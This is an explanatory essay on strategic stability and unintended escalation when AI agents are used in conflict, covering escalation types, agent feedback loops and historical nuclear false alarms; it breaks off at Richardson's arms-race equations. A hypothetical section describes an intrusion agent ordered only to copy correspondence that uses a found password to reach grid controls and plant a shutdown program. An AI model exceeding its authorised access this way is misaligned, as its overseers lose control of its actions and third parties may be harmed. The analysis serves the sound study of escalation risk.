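# Strategic stability and unintended escalation when states and non-state actors use AI agents in conflict

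## What do strategic stability, unintended escalation and agentic feedback loop mean?

In nuclear deterrence theory, strategic stability broadly means a condition in which rival states are not pressured into starting or widening a war they have not deliberately chosen. Strategists developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s for bombers and missiles controlled by two governments. States, criminal groups and activists have since begun to use AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to what they find. Some agents break into computer networks, and others try to change what a population believes. Either kind of operation could go further than its owners intended, or its target could mistake it for something worse. It is an open question whether governments could slide into a conflict this way without any of them choosing it. Discussing that question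 requires terms from both nuclear strategy and software.

### Strategic stability, narrow and broad

The word "stability" came from elementary physics, as Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory, recalled in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), a collection of essays for the US Army War College. A stable equilibrium recovers from a disturbance and an unstable one does not. A nuclear balance could be either, and the number of weapons on each side did not determine which. If one country can destroy another's missiles on the ground, the second has a reason to fire them early. The first knows this, so it has a reason to attack even sooner. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", and it can arise even if neither country wants a war.

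Strategists settled on second-strike capability as the solution, meaning the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. According to Schelling, the United States achieved this in several ways. The air force kept part of its bomber fleet in the air at all times. It gave up missiles that could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, and put quick-launching ones in scattered, hardened silos. The navy put other missiles on submarines that were thought to be impossible to find. A country with such forces can wait to see whether an alarm is false, because it could still retaliate if the attack were real. For the same reason, it was desirable for the enemy to have such forces too. When senators asked Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, why he welcomed invulnerable Soviet forces, he answered that Moscow could hardly consider attacking unless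 it feared that the United States would attack first.

Later users broadened the term. In his chapter of Colby and Gerson, the nuclear-policy scholar James Acton reports three meanings that Edward Warner, an American arms negotiator, had heard. The narrowest is the absence of incentives either to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms-race stability). A wider meaning is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the widest is a world or region in which states live in harmony. Acton complains that Russian officials often leave their meaning unclear, and he cites Chinese authors who doubted that the concept fitted two countries as unequal as China and the United States then were. Specialists still use the narrow sense. A chapter in PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) takes it as the baseline and links it to a joint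 US-Soviet statement on future arms talks.

Acton prefers a narrower definition. He calls a crisis stable if neither side has, or believes it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first *out of fear that the other side is about to*. Arms-race stability means that neither side sees a reason to enlarge or improve its arsenal out of fear that an opponent might gain by striking first in some future crisis. On this view, the two are the same phenomenon on different timescales. A government that fears a first strike can launch nuclear weapons within minutes, raise its alert level within hours or days, redeploy weapons within months and build new ones over years. In October 1969, at the height of a border crisis with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet strike. Nikita Khrushchev's decision to station missiles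 in Cuba in 1962 was in part a slower reaction to a similar fear, after he learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, defines strategic stability more broadly, as a condition in which war should occur only by deliberate choice, when at least one side concludes that it has no other way to protect its core interests. Two governments that both want peace can then get through a crisis without either feeling pushed to strike. Horowitz notes that the idea applies in principle beyond nuclear weapons, though he says AI's effect in the nuclear field depends on how confident states are in their second-strike forces.

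The broad sense fits AI agents better, since an agent acting inside an electricity company's network is not launching a nuclear first strike. But Acton warns that a definition covering every motive for using nuclear weapons first hides the fact that different motives need different remedies, and that a remedy for one danger can worsen another. For example, moving missile launchers out of their bases protects them from attack but raises the odds of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Both terms are therefore worth keeping. Strategic stability describes the outcome, and crisis stability concerns one mechanism that threatens it, the pressure to strike first.

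Critics of strategic stability theory have long objected that wars grow out of politics and that the vulnerability of missiles explains little. Acton agrees that wars grow out of politics, but the theory concerns what happens once relations are already bad, when fear of striking second can turn a dispute that might otherwise have passed into a war. Governments also don't always want as much stability as they can get. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts that Schelling was developing policies for nuclear coercion while he was laying the foundations of the theory. He also sent President Kennedy a memo on nuclear strategy during the Berlin crisis. Some threats work because events might slip out of everyone's control, so leaders sometimes deliberately create a risk of unintended escalation.

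### Escalation and its kinds

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Because this depends on perception, a single missile of a new type may count as escalation while another hundred bombs on the same targets may not. During NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army in 1995, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target because they suited the job. Serb leaders saw this first use of cruise missiles as a major step up, crossing a threshold that existed only in their minds and that NATO's planners had not recognised. A government may not even know its own thresholds in advance. In the 2000s, after decades of work on escalation, American analysts still could not predict with certainty how the US government would react if someone deliberately destroyed its satellites.

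A state escalates deliberately when it knowingly crosses such a threshold, hoping to benefit. For example, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to strangle the British war economy. Sometimes the aim is to send a message. When the United States bombed North Vietnam from 1965, American leaders increased the pressure gradually, hoping that Hanoi would give in to avoid worse.

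Inadvertent escalation occurs when an actor deliberately does something without knowing that it crosses a line that matters to the other side. Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, described the best-known example. In a conventional war in Europe, NATO would have attacked Soviet air-defence radars and hunted Soviet submarines in the Arctic for ordinary military reasons. Some of those submarines carried nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders could have concluded that they were losing their early warning and retaliatory forces, and might have used nuclear weapons out of fear of losing them. *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (Posen, 1982) examines how such pressures push leaders towards choices they never meant to make. *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992) traces these pressures to the normal conduct of land, naval and air warfare, without any malfunction or desire for nuclear war on either side.

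His European war was hypothetical, but China's entry into the Korean War is a real example. As United Nations forces drove into North Korea in late 1950, Washington considered and dismissed the idea that China might intervene. Beijing had tried to signal that it would fight, but did so too subtly and did not realise that the signal had failed. Historians long placed the line that would bring China into the war at the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, until work in Chinese records pointed to the 38th parallel, much further south.

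Accidental escalation, by contrast, begins with an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised step. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities systematically. A soldier who misunderstands or ignores his government's wishes can also cause accidental escalation, even if he fires deliberately.

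Unintended escalation covers both inadvertent and accidental escalation, which need different remedies. Threats can deter a government from escalating deliberately, but they do little against inadvertent escalation, because the actor does not realize it is making that choice. It needs to know the other side's thresholds, which the other side may hesitate to disclose because naming a sensitive point reveals a weakness. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, clear orders and supervision close to where the work happens. In practice, one episode can combine accidental and deliberate escalation, as when bombs fell on London by mistake and the reply was deliberate. Conflicts escalate by accident but almost never de-escalate by accident, so errors are unlikely to cancel out.

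A catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party sets off, for instance by staging an attack that one of them blames on the other.

### The parts of an agent, and one turn of its loop

*The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency when its environment and goal are more complex, when it does more on its own, and when it adapts better. Current agents are built around large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but an agent keeps working where a chatbot would answer and wait for the next question.

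Five parts make this possible. The model chooses the next step. The goal is an instruction, usually a few sentences written by a person. Tools are programs the model can run, such as a web browser, a password tester or an email account. Memory records what the agent has tried and what happened. Observation is whatever comes back from the outside world after each step, such as a web page, an error message or a reply from a stranger. Rickli and Knappe divide the agent slightly differently, into modules for perception, cognition, action and learning. They stress that people still set the broad goals and that the agent breaks these into subtasks. Much of the trouble can start with this division of labour, because a harmless-sounding goal may have a subtask that another party considers unacceptable.

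Suppose a company tells an agent to find out-of-date software on its own network. A control program passes the model the goal, the notes so far and a list of tools. The model writes a command that asks one server for its version number, and the control program runs it. The server rejects the command, but its error message mentions a second server. The control program adds that message to the notes and passes everything back to the model, which now writes a command for the second server. In one turn of the loop, the agent has moved on to a server that no person picked and that the company's managers may have forgotten existed.

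An agentic feedback loop is this cycle of acting, observing the effect and choosing the next act without a human decision in between. In the example, the agent is the only active party because the servers only respond to its requests. The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal, runs out of budget or gets stuck.

If a second agent defends the network, the two agents' loops become coupled, because each side's output is the other side's input. For example, the intruding agent tries a password, and the defending agent locks the account and begins to probe the machine the attempt came from. The intruding agent detects the probe and the loss of its route, and opens two more routes, which look to the defending agent like a widening attack. Each agent may be doing exactly what its owner asked, but neither owner has designed or tested how the two agents interact. Loops can also couple through people.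 If an agent spreads a rumour, a minister responds on television, and the agent adjusts the rumour to fit the response, the minister is part of the loop even if he doesn't know it.

### Where the human stands

People can relate to such a loop in three ways. A person "in the loop" approves each action before it happens. A person "on the loop" supervises while the agent works and can stop it. A person "out of the loop" sets the goal beforehand and sees only the result.

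Strictly speaking, an agent that needs approval for every act has no agentic feedback loop, because a human decision falls between observation and the next act. How much protection this gives depends on the person. Someone who approves two hundred requests in an afternoon may stop reading them, which is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it sufficiently. If a supervisor instead has a stop button, they need to notice a wrong step, understand it and press the button before the step takes effect. When the owner sets only the goal, the only limits are the agent's instructions and what it can access. One operation can combine all three arrangements. For example, an agent may be free to read files but need approval for anything that switches a machine off.

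Human approval is better at preventing accidental escalation than inadvertent escalation. A careful officer will catch an agent that strays outside its orders, but will approve a step within those orders that crosses a foreign government's unstated red line, because he doesn't know about the line either. The target of an operation can seldom tell what role the human played, because it sees only what happened on its own machines.

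### One intrusion, four classifications

In a hypothetical case, engineers at a power company in country B find an intruder in their network one January night. The intruder entered through servers in country A, reached the computers that control a whole region's circuit breakers, copied the wiring diagrams and hid a program that could switch the breakers off. The engineers remove the program before it does anything. At least four explanations would fit this evidence.

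If A's leaders ordered a blackout for the following morning, the escalation was deliberate. If they also wanted the war that might follow, that war would be compatible with strategic stability in Horowitz's sense, because they chose it.

A's intelligence service may instead have had orders to spy on B's grid by learning how it works and keeping a way back in. A's leaders consider this routine, but B's leaders regard any foreign presence on the computers that control the breakers as the start of an attack. The escalation is inadvertent because A intended the act but didn't realize it would cross a line for B. Such spying is hard to distinguish from preparation for an attack, since a way back in is equally useful for espionage and sabotage.

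In another version, the service ordered an agent to copy correspondence from the company's office network and do nothing else. The agent found an engineer's password in an email, used it to open more files, and planted the program to keep its access. Nobody in authority intended that step, so the escalation was accidental. This classification depends on the orders. If A's officers had told the agent to gather "everything useful" and set no limits, they could not easily call its move to the breaker computers unauthorised, and the case would be closer to inadvertent escalation.

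Finally, A may have had nothing to do with the intrusion. In this case, a third party, either another state or an armed group, rented servers in A and copied the habits of A's hackers so that B would blame A. The third party acted deliberately, in an attempt to start a catalytic war between A and B. A's ambassador is telling the truth when he says that his government knows nothing about the intrusion, but he would have said the same if it had ordered the blackout.

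## Have accidents and false alarms ever started a war?

No false alarm has led to nuclear war, and few, if any, modern wars have started from a malfunction or a stray shot without political leaders choosing to fight. But in 1964 the US government retaliated for an attack that had not taken place, and a much larger war followed. The table compares that case with eight others.

| Episode | What happened | What people believed | Time available | What stopped or drove escalation |
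|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray U-2, 27 October 1962 | An American spy plane strayed over the Soviet far east | Moscow could have taken it for a bomber | Roughly an hour | Soviet fighters could not reach it, and the pilot got home |
| Submarine B-59, 27 October 1962 | US forces harassed a surfaced Soviet submarine | The captain thought war had begun | A few minutes | A fellow officer saw that the Americans were signalling |
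| Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August 1964 | Two US destroyers reported a torpedo attack that never occurred | Washington accepted the report | About half a day | President Johnson ordered air strikes |
| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | A simulated attack appeared on live warning screens | A full Soviet attack might be under way | Minutes | Radars and satellites showed nothing |
| NORAD, 3 and 6 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile counts on screens | Bomber commanders took precautions; others doubted the data | About half an hour on 3 June | Sensors showed no launches |
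| Soviet satellites, 26 September 1983 | Software misread sunlight as missile launches | The computer reported several US missiles | Minutes | The duty officer judged the alarm false |
| Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995 | Russian radar detected a research rocket | It resembled a submarine-launched missile | Minutes | Its path led away from Russia |
| Indian missile, 9 March 2022 | India fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake | Pakistan knew it came from India, but not why | Under seven minutes of flight | It killed nobody, and Pakistan chose to protest |
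| Przewodów, 15 November 2022 | A missile killed two people in a Polish village | Early reports blamed Russia | About a day | Allied governments waited for evidence |

### The Cuban missile crisis and the Gulf of Tonkin

On the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, Captain Charles Maultsby of the US Air Force was flying a U-2 to the North Pole to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars, and he strayed over the Soviet Chukotka peninsula. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to protect him. Maultsby ran short of fuel, glided much of the way back and landed safely. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that such a plane could easily be mistaken for a nuclear bomber. Nobody in Washington had intended the flight as a signal, and Kennedy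 did not know about it until it had gone wrong.

That night a Soviet submarine, B-59, had to surface near Cuba to charge its batteries. It carried one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, translated the only public account by Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board. He described planes passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, searchlights, more than 300 cannon shells, depth charges and destroyers cutting across the submarine's path. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, came up from below and could not understand what was happening.

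Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, said in 2012 that Savitsky believed war had started. By Ketov's account, Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

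Neither Ketov nor the B-59 officers who later confirmed the order witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov avoided the subject of nuclear weapons, but he did point out that if the captain had dived by instinct, nobody underwater would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or past it. The crew were also in poor shape to judge. The National Security Archive found evidence of extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns on the submarines.

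Two years later, a government did act on a mistake. North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August 1964. On the night of 4 August, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack, relying mainly on radar and sonar. Within hours the commander on the scene, John Herrick, cabled that many of the contacts looked doubtful, that the *Maddox* had made no visual sightings, and that Washington should evaluate everything before acting. Intercepted North Vietnamese messages seemed to confirm the second attack, but they probably concerned the fight two days earlier. President Johnson announced air strikes on television about half a day after the first reports. On 7 August Congress gave him broad authority to use force in the region.

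Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency, later concluded that no attack had taken place on 4 August and that the agency had left out most of the intercepts that suggested this. This is the clearest case in this section of a misperception contributing to a wider war, but the war might have grown anyway. Johnson's officials had drafted a congressional resolution months earlier, and he sent large ground forces only in 1965, after further attacks and decisions. The false report affected when the United States first bombed North Vietnam and how easily Johnson got congressional authority to use force, but we can only guess whether it affected much else.

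### False warnings of nuclear attack

In November 1979, according to the National Security Archive, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, falsely showed 1,400 Soviet missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) lists three other command centres whose screens showed the same attack, which made a local fault seem unlikely. Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their planes, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president on board. But US radar sites reported nothing unusual, and relations with Moscow were calm enough for officers to be sceptical. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that satellite data had not confirmed any missiles after six minutes.

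NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow moved into the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, as a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

The false alarms of June 1980 are more revealing, because officers escalated their response while doubting the data. Pavel Podvig (2023) reconstructed the events from declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*. To check the circuits, NORAD's computers constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero. A chip costing less than fifty cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

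At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, the screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes a duty officer had ordered crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD gave an all-clear at 2:28, but more false numbers followed, including 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. At 2:40 NORAD judged the information false. At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless raised the alert to a higher-level conference, and two minutes later the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference ended at 2:57.

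A Senate report said that all the command posts were convinced the data were wrong, and that the officer called the higher-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig thinks this account is too generous and that the officers were following checklists that gave them no way to declare the display untrustworthy and stop. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error, it happened again, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews back to their planes.

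In a well-known account of one false alarm, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call in the middle of the night about 250 Soviet missiles and then another about 2,200. He was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the account because that day's alarm came in the middle of the night.

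In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system's computer reported one missile launch and then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, saw nothing on the visual feed and reported a false alarm. He reasoned that an attack out of the blue was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the system was new and unreliable. Horowitz writes that if Petrov had trusted the computer, nuclear war could easily have resulted.

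Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, disputes the popular story that Petrov alone saved the world. The alarm apparently went up the chain of command automatically, and several levels of officers stood between Petrov and any decision. If the leadership had believed the alarm, they would probably have done no more than send a "preliminary command", which made a later launch order physically possible. Soviet practice was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Podvig relies mostly on memoirs and interviews, because almost no Soviet documents on such accidents are available, but his explanation of the procedure still makes the popular story hard to accept.

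The danger of an alarm therefore depends heavily on how a country plans to respond to it. The Soviet Union could wait because it expected enough of its missiles to survive an attack for it to retaliate, which is the argument for second-strike capability. The United States had a plan to launch under attack, before the incoming missiles landed. Russia's published doctrine of 2020 and its 2024 revision also mention responding to reliable data about a launch, although Podvig doubts that this has become the preferred option.

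The evidence on the Norwegian rocket incident also falls short of its reputation. A scientific rocket for studying the northern lights, larger than any previously launched from that site, followed a path like that of an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had sent a warning, but it apparently did not reach the radar operators. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) reports this statement along with a former CIA official's claim that the incident was the most dangerous moment of the missile age, and Podvig's rating of "3 out of 10". Podvig thinks that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin that day and that his staff may have staged the briefcase scene afterwards. Yeltsin had a motive to exaggerate, since the war in Chechnya had made his army look weak.

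### Two stray missiles in 2022

On 9 March 2022 an unarmed Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu. It was in Pakistani airspace for less than four minutes, too short a time to consult anyone in Delhi. India admitted the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. Pakistan protested that India had not warned it promptly and demanded a joint investigation, but did not retaliate. The two countries were not in an acute crisis, and the missile hurt nobody. Pakistan might have responded differently if the missile had carried a warhead or landed during a crisis.

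The missile that hit Przewodów, close to the Ukrainian border, killed people and fell during one of Russia's heaviest bombardments of Ukraine. Poland is a NATO member, so a Russian attack could have brought the alliance into the war. A news outlet reported early on, citing an American intelligence official, that Russian missiles had crossed the border. Poland raised the readiness of some units. President Biden then said that the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely, and the next day Polish and NATO leaders said that a Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably gone astray. Ukraine's president continued to blame Russia. Allied governments could examine tracking data and wreckage without the pressure of a further attack on Poland.

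### Do accidents cause wars, or do decisions?

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that no war is accidental. He thought governments go to war because they expect to do better by fighting, but fail to foresee how long and bloody the war will be. Reiter (2025), in *Brinkmanship*, finds that inadvertent escalation to war has almost never happened since 1945, and that the few exceptions did not come from states deliberately risking it to make a threat believable. He concludes that leaders want to decide for themselves whether to go to war. This goes against Schelling's view that governments sometimes benefit from letting a situation get slightly out of control.

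Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, makes a similar case in CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024). When a Soviet crew shot down another U-2 over Cuba on 27 October 1962, American leaders held off retaliating. An Iranian-backed drone strike killed three US soldiers in January 2024 without starting a war between Washington and Tehran. That April, Iran attacked Israel with a large salvo of drones and missiles, and no full-scale war followed. Israel and Iran did fight one in June 2025, but it began with a planned Israeli offensive.

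Pottinger and Turpin (2024), writing about the defence of Taiwan, see fear of accidental war as a danger in itself. They describe an "accidental war fallacy" and worry that Taipei and Washington will become so tentative that they signal weakness and invite a deliberate attack. This is a reasonable worry about policy, but it does not show that accidents are harmless.

*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, takes a much darker view of the false alarms, treating them as "normal accidents", failures that complicated, tightly linked systems will eventually produce however careful their staff are. As the National Security Archive summarises his argument, officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. If a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the alarms, or if relations had been worse, nervous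 officers might have launched bombers or done something more drastic. Other writers on nuclear luck add that good outcomes sometimes depended on things nobody had planned, such as the blocked stairway on B-59.

Some wars do support Sagan's argument. Szarejko and Arquilla (2021) point out in *Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age* that honest mistakes and unauthorised violence set off several conflicts between the United States and Native American groups in early American history. These were mostly small wars on a frontier where governments had weak control over their own people, so they are a poor guide to nuclear crises, though perhaps a better one to conflicts involving activists and hired hackers.

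The most contested case is July 1914. In the familiar account, Europe's armies had timetables so rigid that one mobilisation forced the next. Russia's general mobilisation set off Germany's, and Germany's war plan required an immediate attack through Belgium on France, even though the crisis had started in the Balkans. A roundtable of the Robert Jervis International Security Studies Forum discusses the reply of the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who argued that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up on peace after weeks of strain and let events take their course. Trachtenberg called this an "abdication of control", as distinct from a loss of control. He also argued that the theory of inadvertent war rests to an extraordinary degree on one interpretation of this episode.

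If he is right, the theory loses its best-known example. But his account still gives the military machinery a role, because Bethmann decided to stop resisting a process already under way. A leader could make a similar choice by leaving an automated operation running.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as an accidental war. If it means a war that nobody decided to fight, Blainey is close to right, because even a reply to a false alarm needs an order from someone. But a leader who orders air strikes after a phantom attack has acted on an error, and the error still matters even if the strikes were deliberate. Tonkin fits this description, and so, on a smaller scale, does the raid on Berlin that followed the mistaken bombing of London in 1940. This second meaning matters more for AI agents, because an agent that could not start a war by itself could still supply the false belief or the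 pretext on which a government acts.

### Why near misses cannot settle the odds

Chatham House (2022), a London research institute, notes that experts still disagree about which historical cases were close calls. Even with a perfect list, the probability of war would remain very uncertain.

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, compares the nuclear record to a weighted coin that has come up tails, meaning no war, sixty-six times in a row. If the chance of war each year is *p*, the chance of sixty-six years without one is (1 − *p*)^66. This is 94% for a yearly risk of one in a thousand, 52% for one in a hundred and 7% for one in twenty-five. The clean record makes very high risks unlikely, but it is too short to show whether the yearly risk is one in a thousand or one in a hundred. Over a century, those risks mean roughly a 10% and a 63% chance of war.

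Hellman proposes to learn more about the risk of war by studying how close past crises came to it. A near miss is evidence that war was a real possibility. He thinks the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was a near miss, and Kennedy later put the odds that it would lead to war between one in three and even. It is hard to judge how close an incident came to war, because false alarms that officers caught in time show both that the system produces errors and that it catches them.

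One way to estimate the risk more precisely is to break the path to war into steps. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, did this with fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that must combine to produce a disaster, and Poisson processes, which describe events that occur at random at some average rate. In the simplest version, the expected number of wars per year is the average number of serious false alarms per year multiplied by the chance that leaders would act on one.

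Historical records help estimate how often false alarms occur. In 1979 and 1980, the US warning system recorded 1,500 to 2,000 events a year that triggered the lowest level of conference, and officers judged fewer than 100 a year to be possible threats to North America. But the chance that a government would act on a false alarm is a guess, because nobody has observed one launching nuclear weapons in response. The historical record is compatible with very different estimates. With two serious alarms a year, a one-in-1,000 chance of acting on each gives a war every 500 years on average, while a one-in-100,000 chance gives one every 50,000 years.

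The chance of acting on an alarm also changes with circumstances. The calm that made officers sceptical in November 1979 would be missing in a crisis, when warning systems are busier and leaders more fearful. Averaging over quiet years could therefore badly understate the danger during a crisis. The list of cases is also unreliable. The Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost 40 years, while accounts of the Norwegian rocket became more frightening as they were retold. The list also suffers from survivorship bias, since there might be no one to compile it if the worst case had happened.

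Bennett contrasts this with airline safety and anaesthesia, where studying near misses has greatly reduced harm. Those fields have frequent, identifiable incidents and few people who want a disaster, whereas nuclear crises are rare and the people in them threaten each other on purpose. James Scouras, who studies nuclear risk at Johns Hopkins University, describes close calls as a necessary but incomplete and uncertain guide to the future. They are more useful for understanding how an escalation might start or stop than for estimating how often that happens.

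### What has stopped escalation

Time helped in most of these cases. In October 1979, a false report of a submarine missile off Oregon reached William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The governments dealing with Przewodów had a day. How much time leaders have often depends on choices made years earlier, such as whether to build forces that can survive an attack. Chatham House's main recommendations include buying time for decisions.

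A second source of information helps if it is independent of the first. In 1979 four command centres showed the same false attack because all four received it from the same computers, and only the radars and satellites could show that there was no attack. In the Gulf of Tonkin, the intercepted messages looked like independent confirmation of an attack but probably described a different battle.

Sceptical people have caught errors that machines missed. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty Soviet missile command centres, and only one obeyed. Podvig thinks the poor reliability of Soviet equipment helped, because operators were used to its mistakes. If he is right, a better warning system could weaken this safeguard, because people would have less reason to doubt it when it failed. Doubt is also not always enough, since officers who doubted their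 screens during the June 1980 alarms still carried on through the checklist.

A working channel, such as a hotline, a launch notice or a signal lamp, lets one side explain itself to the other. The message has to reach the person watching the radar, which Norway's notice apparently did not. Using a channel can also make relations worse. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that parts of his message were "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow answered that this reply was not satisfactory. After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and raise their own. An unnamed official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

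All of this depends on a leader who wants to avoid war and is willing to look weak for a while. Kennedy held back after losing a plane and its pilot. He could not have done the same about B-59, because no one in Washington knew what was happening on its conning tower. In August 1964 Johnson had several hours to decide, and a commander on the scene advised him to wait. But he was also campaigning against an opponent who called him soft on communism, and he ordered the strikes that night.

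## When does a chain of reactions grow, and when does it die out?

If Soviet officers had answered the American alert of June 1980 with one of their own, American officers would have faced a real Soviet alert and had a reason to escalate further. Such a chain of reactions can grow or die out, depending on how strongly each side reacts to the other and how strongly cost, fatigue or caution restrains it. Most of the theory is older than AI agents, but two accidents with pricing and trading programs show what can happen when machines react instead of people.

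### Fear of the other side's fear

Schelling explained the reciprocal fear of surprise attack with an example. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may think the burglar thinks so, and each layer of suspicion seems to give both of them another reason to fire first. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND Corporation paper, examines whether such suspicion could really lead two people who reason correctly to shoot.

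Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) works through an example. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known probability of attacking irrationally or by mistake. Suppose this is 20% for both. If both choose to hold back, each can expect 0.64 on average, while a side that chooses to attack can expect only 0.4, so both hold back. If the probability is 80%, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The choice changes at 50%. Below that level, fear adds nothing to the original risk, and above it war is certain. One unreliable side is enough to cause war, because the other attacks in self-defence and the first, expecting this, attacks too.

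Schelling's model of two armed men produced a gradual spiral only when he assumed that they reacted out of nervousness instead of calculating their best action. Each man's nervousness then increases the other's, and both become more likely to shoot. A simple defence program that blocks, probes or strikes back whenever a threat score rises also reacts without calculating. An AI agent can compare options before it acts, so it could behave like either the calculating men or the nervous ones, depending on its instructions and how well it reasons.

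Speed can matter even to Schelling's calculating players. In another version, they take turns, with a small chance of an unjustified attack at each turn. These chances accumulate, and if a player foresees that the total will pass the limit, whoever moves first attacks at once. With a 1% chance per turn and the same payoffs, the total passes 50% after 69 turns each. That takes about ten weeks for sides that move once a day, and just over an hour for machines that move once a minute. This assumes that a fast move is as risky as a slow one. If the total risk does not depend on the number of turns, as in another of Schelling's variants, extra turns make no difference.

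He also found that a side can gain by making itself less able to surprise its enemy, or even by paying to improve the enemy's warning system. He compared this to business partners who distrust each other and each put a padlock on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. McNamara welcomed invulnerable Soviet forces for the same reason.

### Firmness or reassurance

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two explanations of hostile behaviour. In the spiral model, a state arms or probes because it is afraid. Its neighbour takes this as a threat and responds in kind, which confirms the first state's fear. In the deterrence model, the state is testing how much it can get away with, and a mild response encourages it to go further.

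Suppose that B finds A's software scanning its electricity network. If A is afraid of B, as the spiral model assumes, B should offer reassurance and keep its response small. If A is looking for weakness, as the deterrence model assumes, B should respond firmly and make the consequences clear. Following the wrong model makes matters worse. The usual examples are July 1914 for the spiral model, although Trachtenberg's work casts doubt on that example, and the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s for the deterrence model.

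Choosing between the models means judging the opponent's intentions, which even experienced diplomats find hard. Whoever writes the rules for an automated defence has to make some of that judgement in advance, perhaps without knowing who the opponent will be.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician who also pioneered modern weather forecasting, had already put the nervous version into equations. His *Arms and Insecurity*, which appeared as a book in 1960, after his death, describes an arms race between two sides:

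*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

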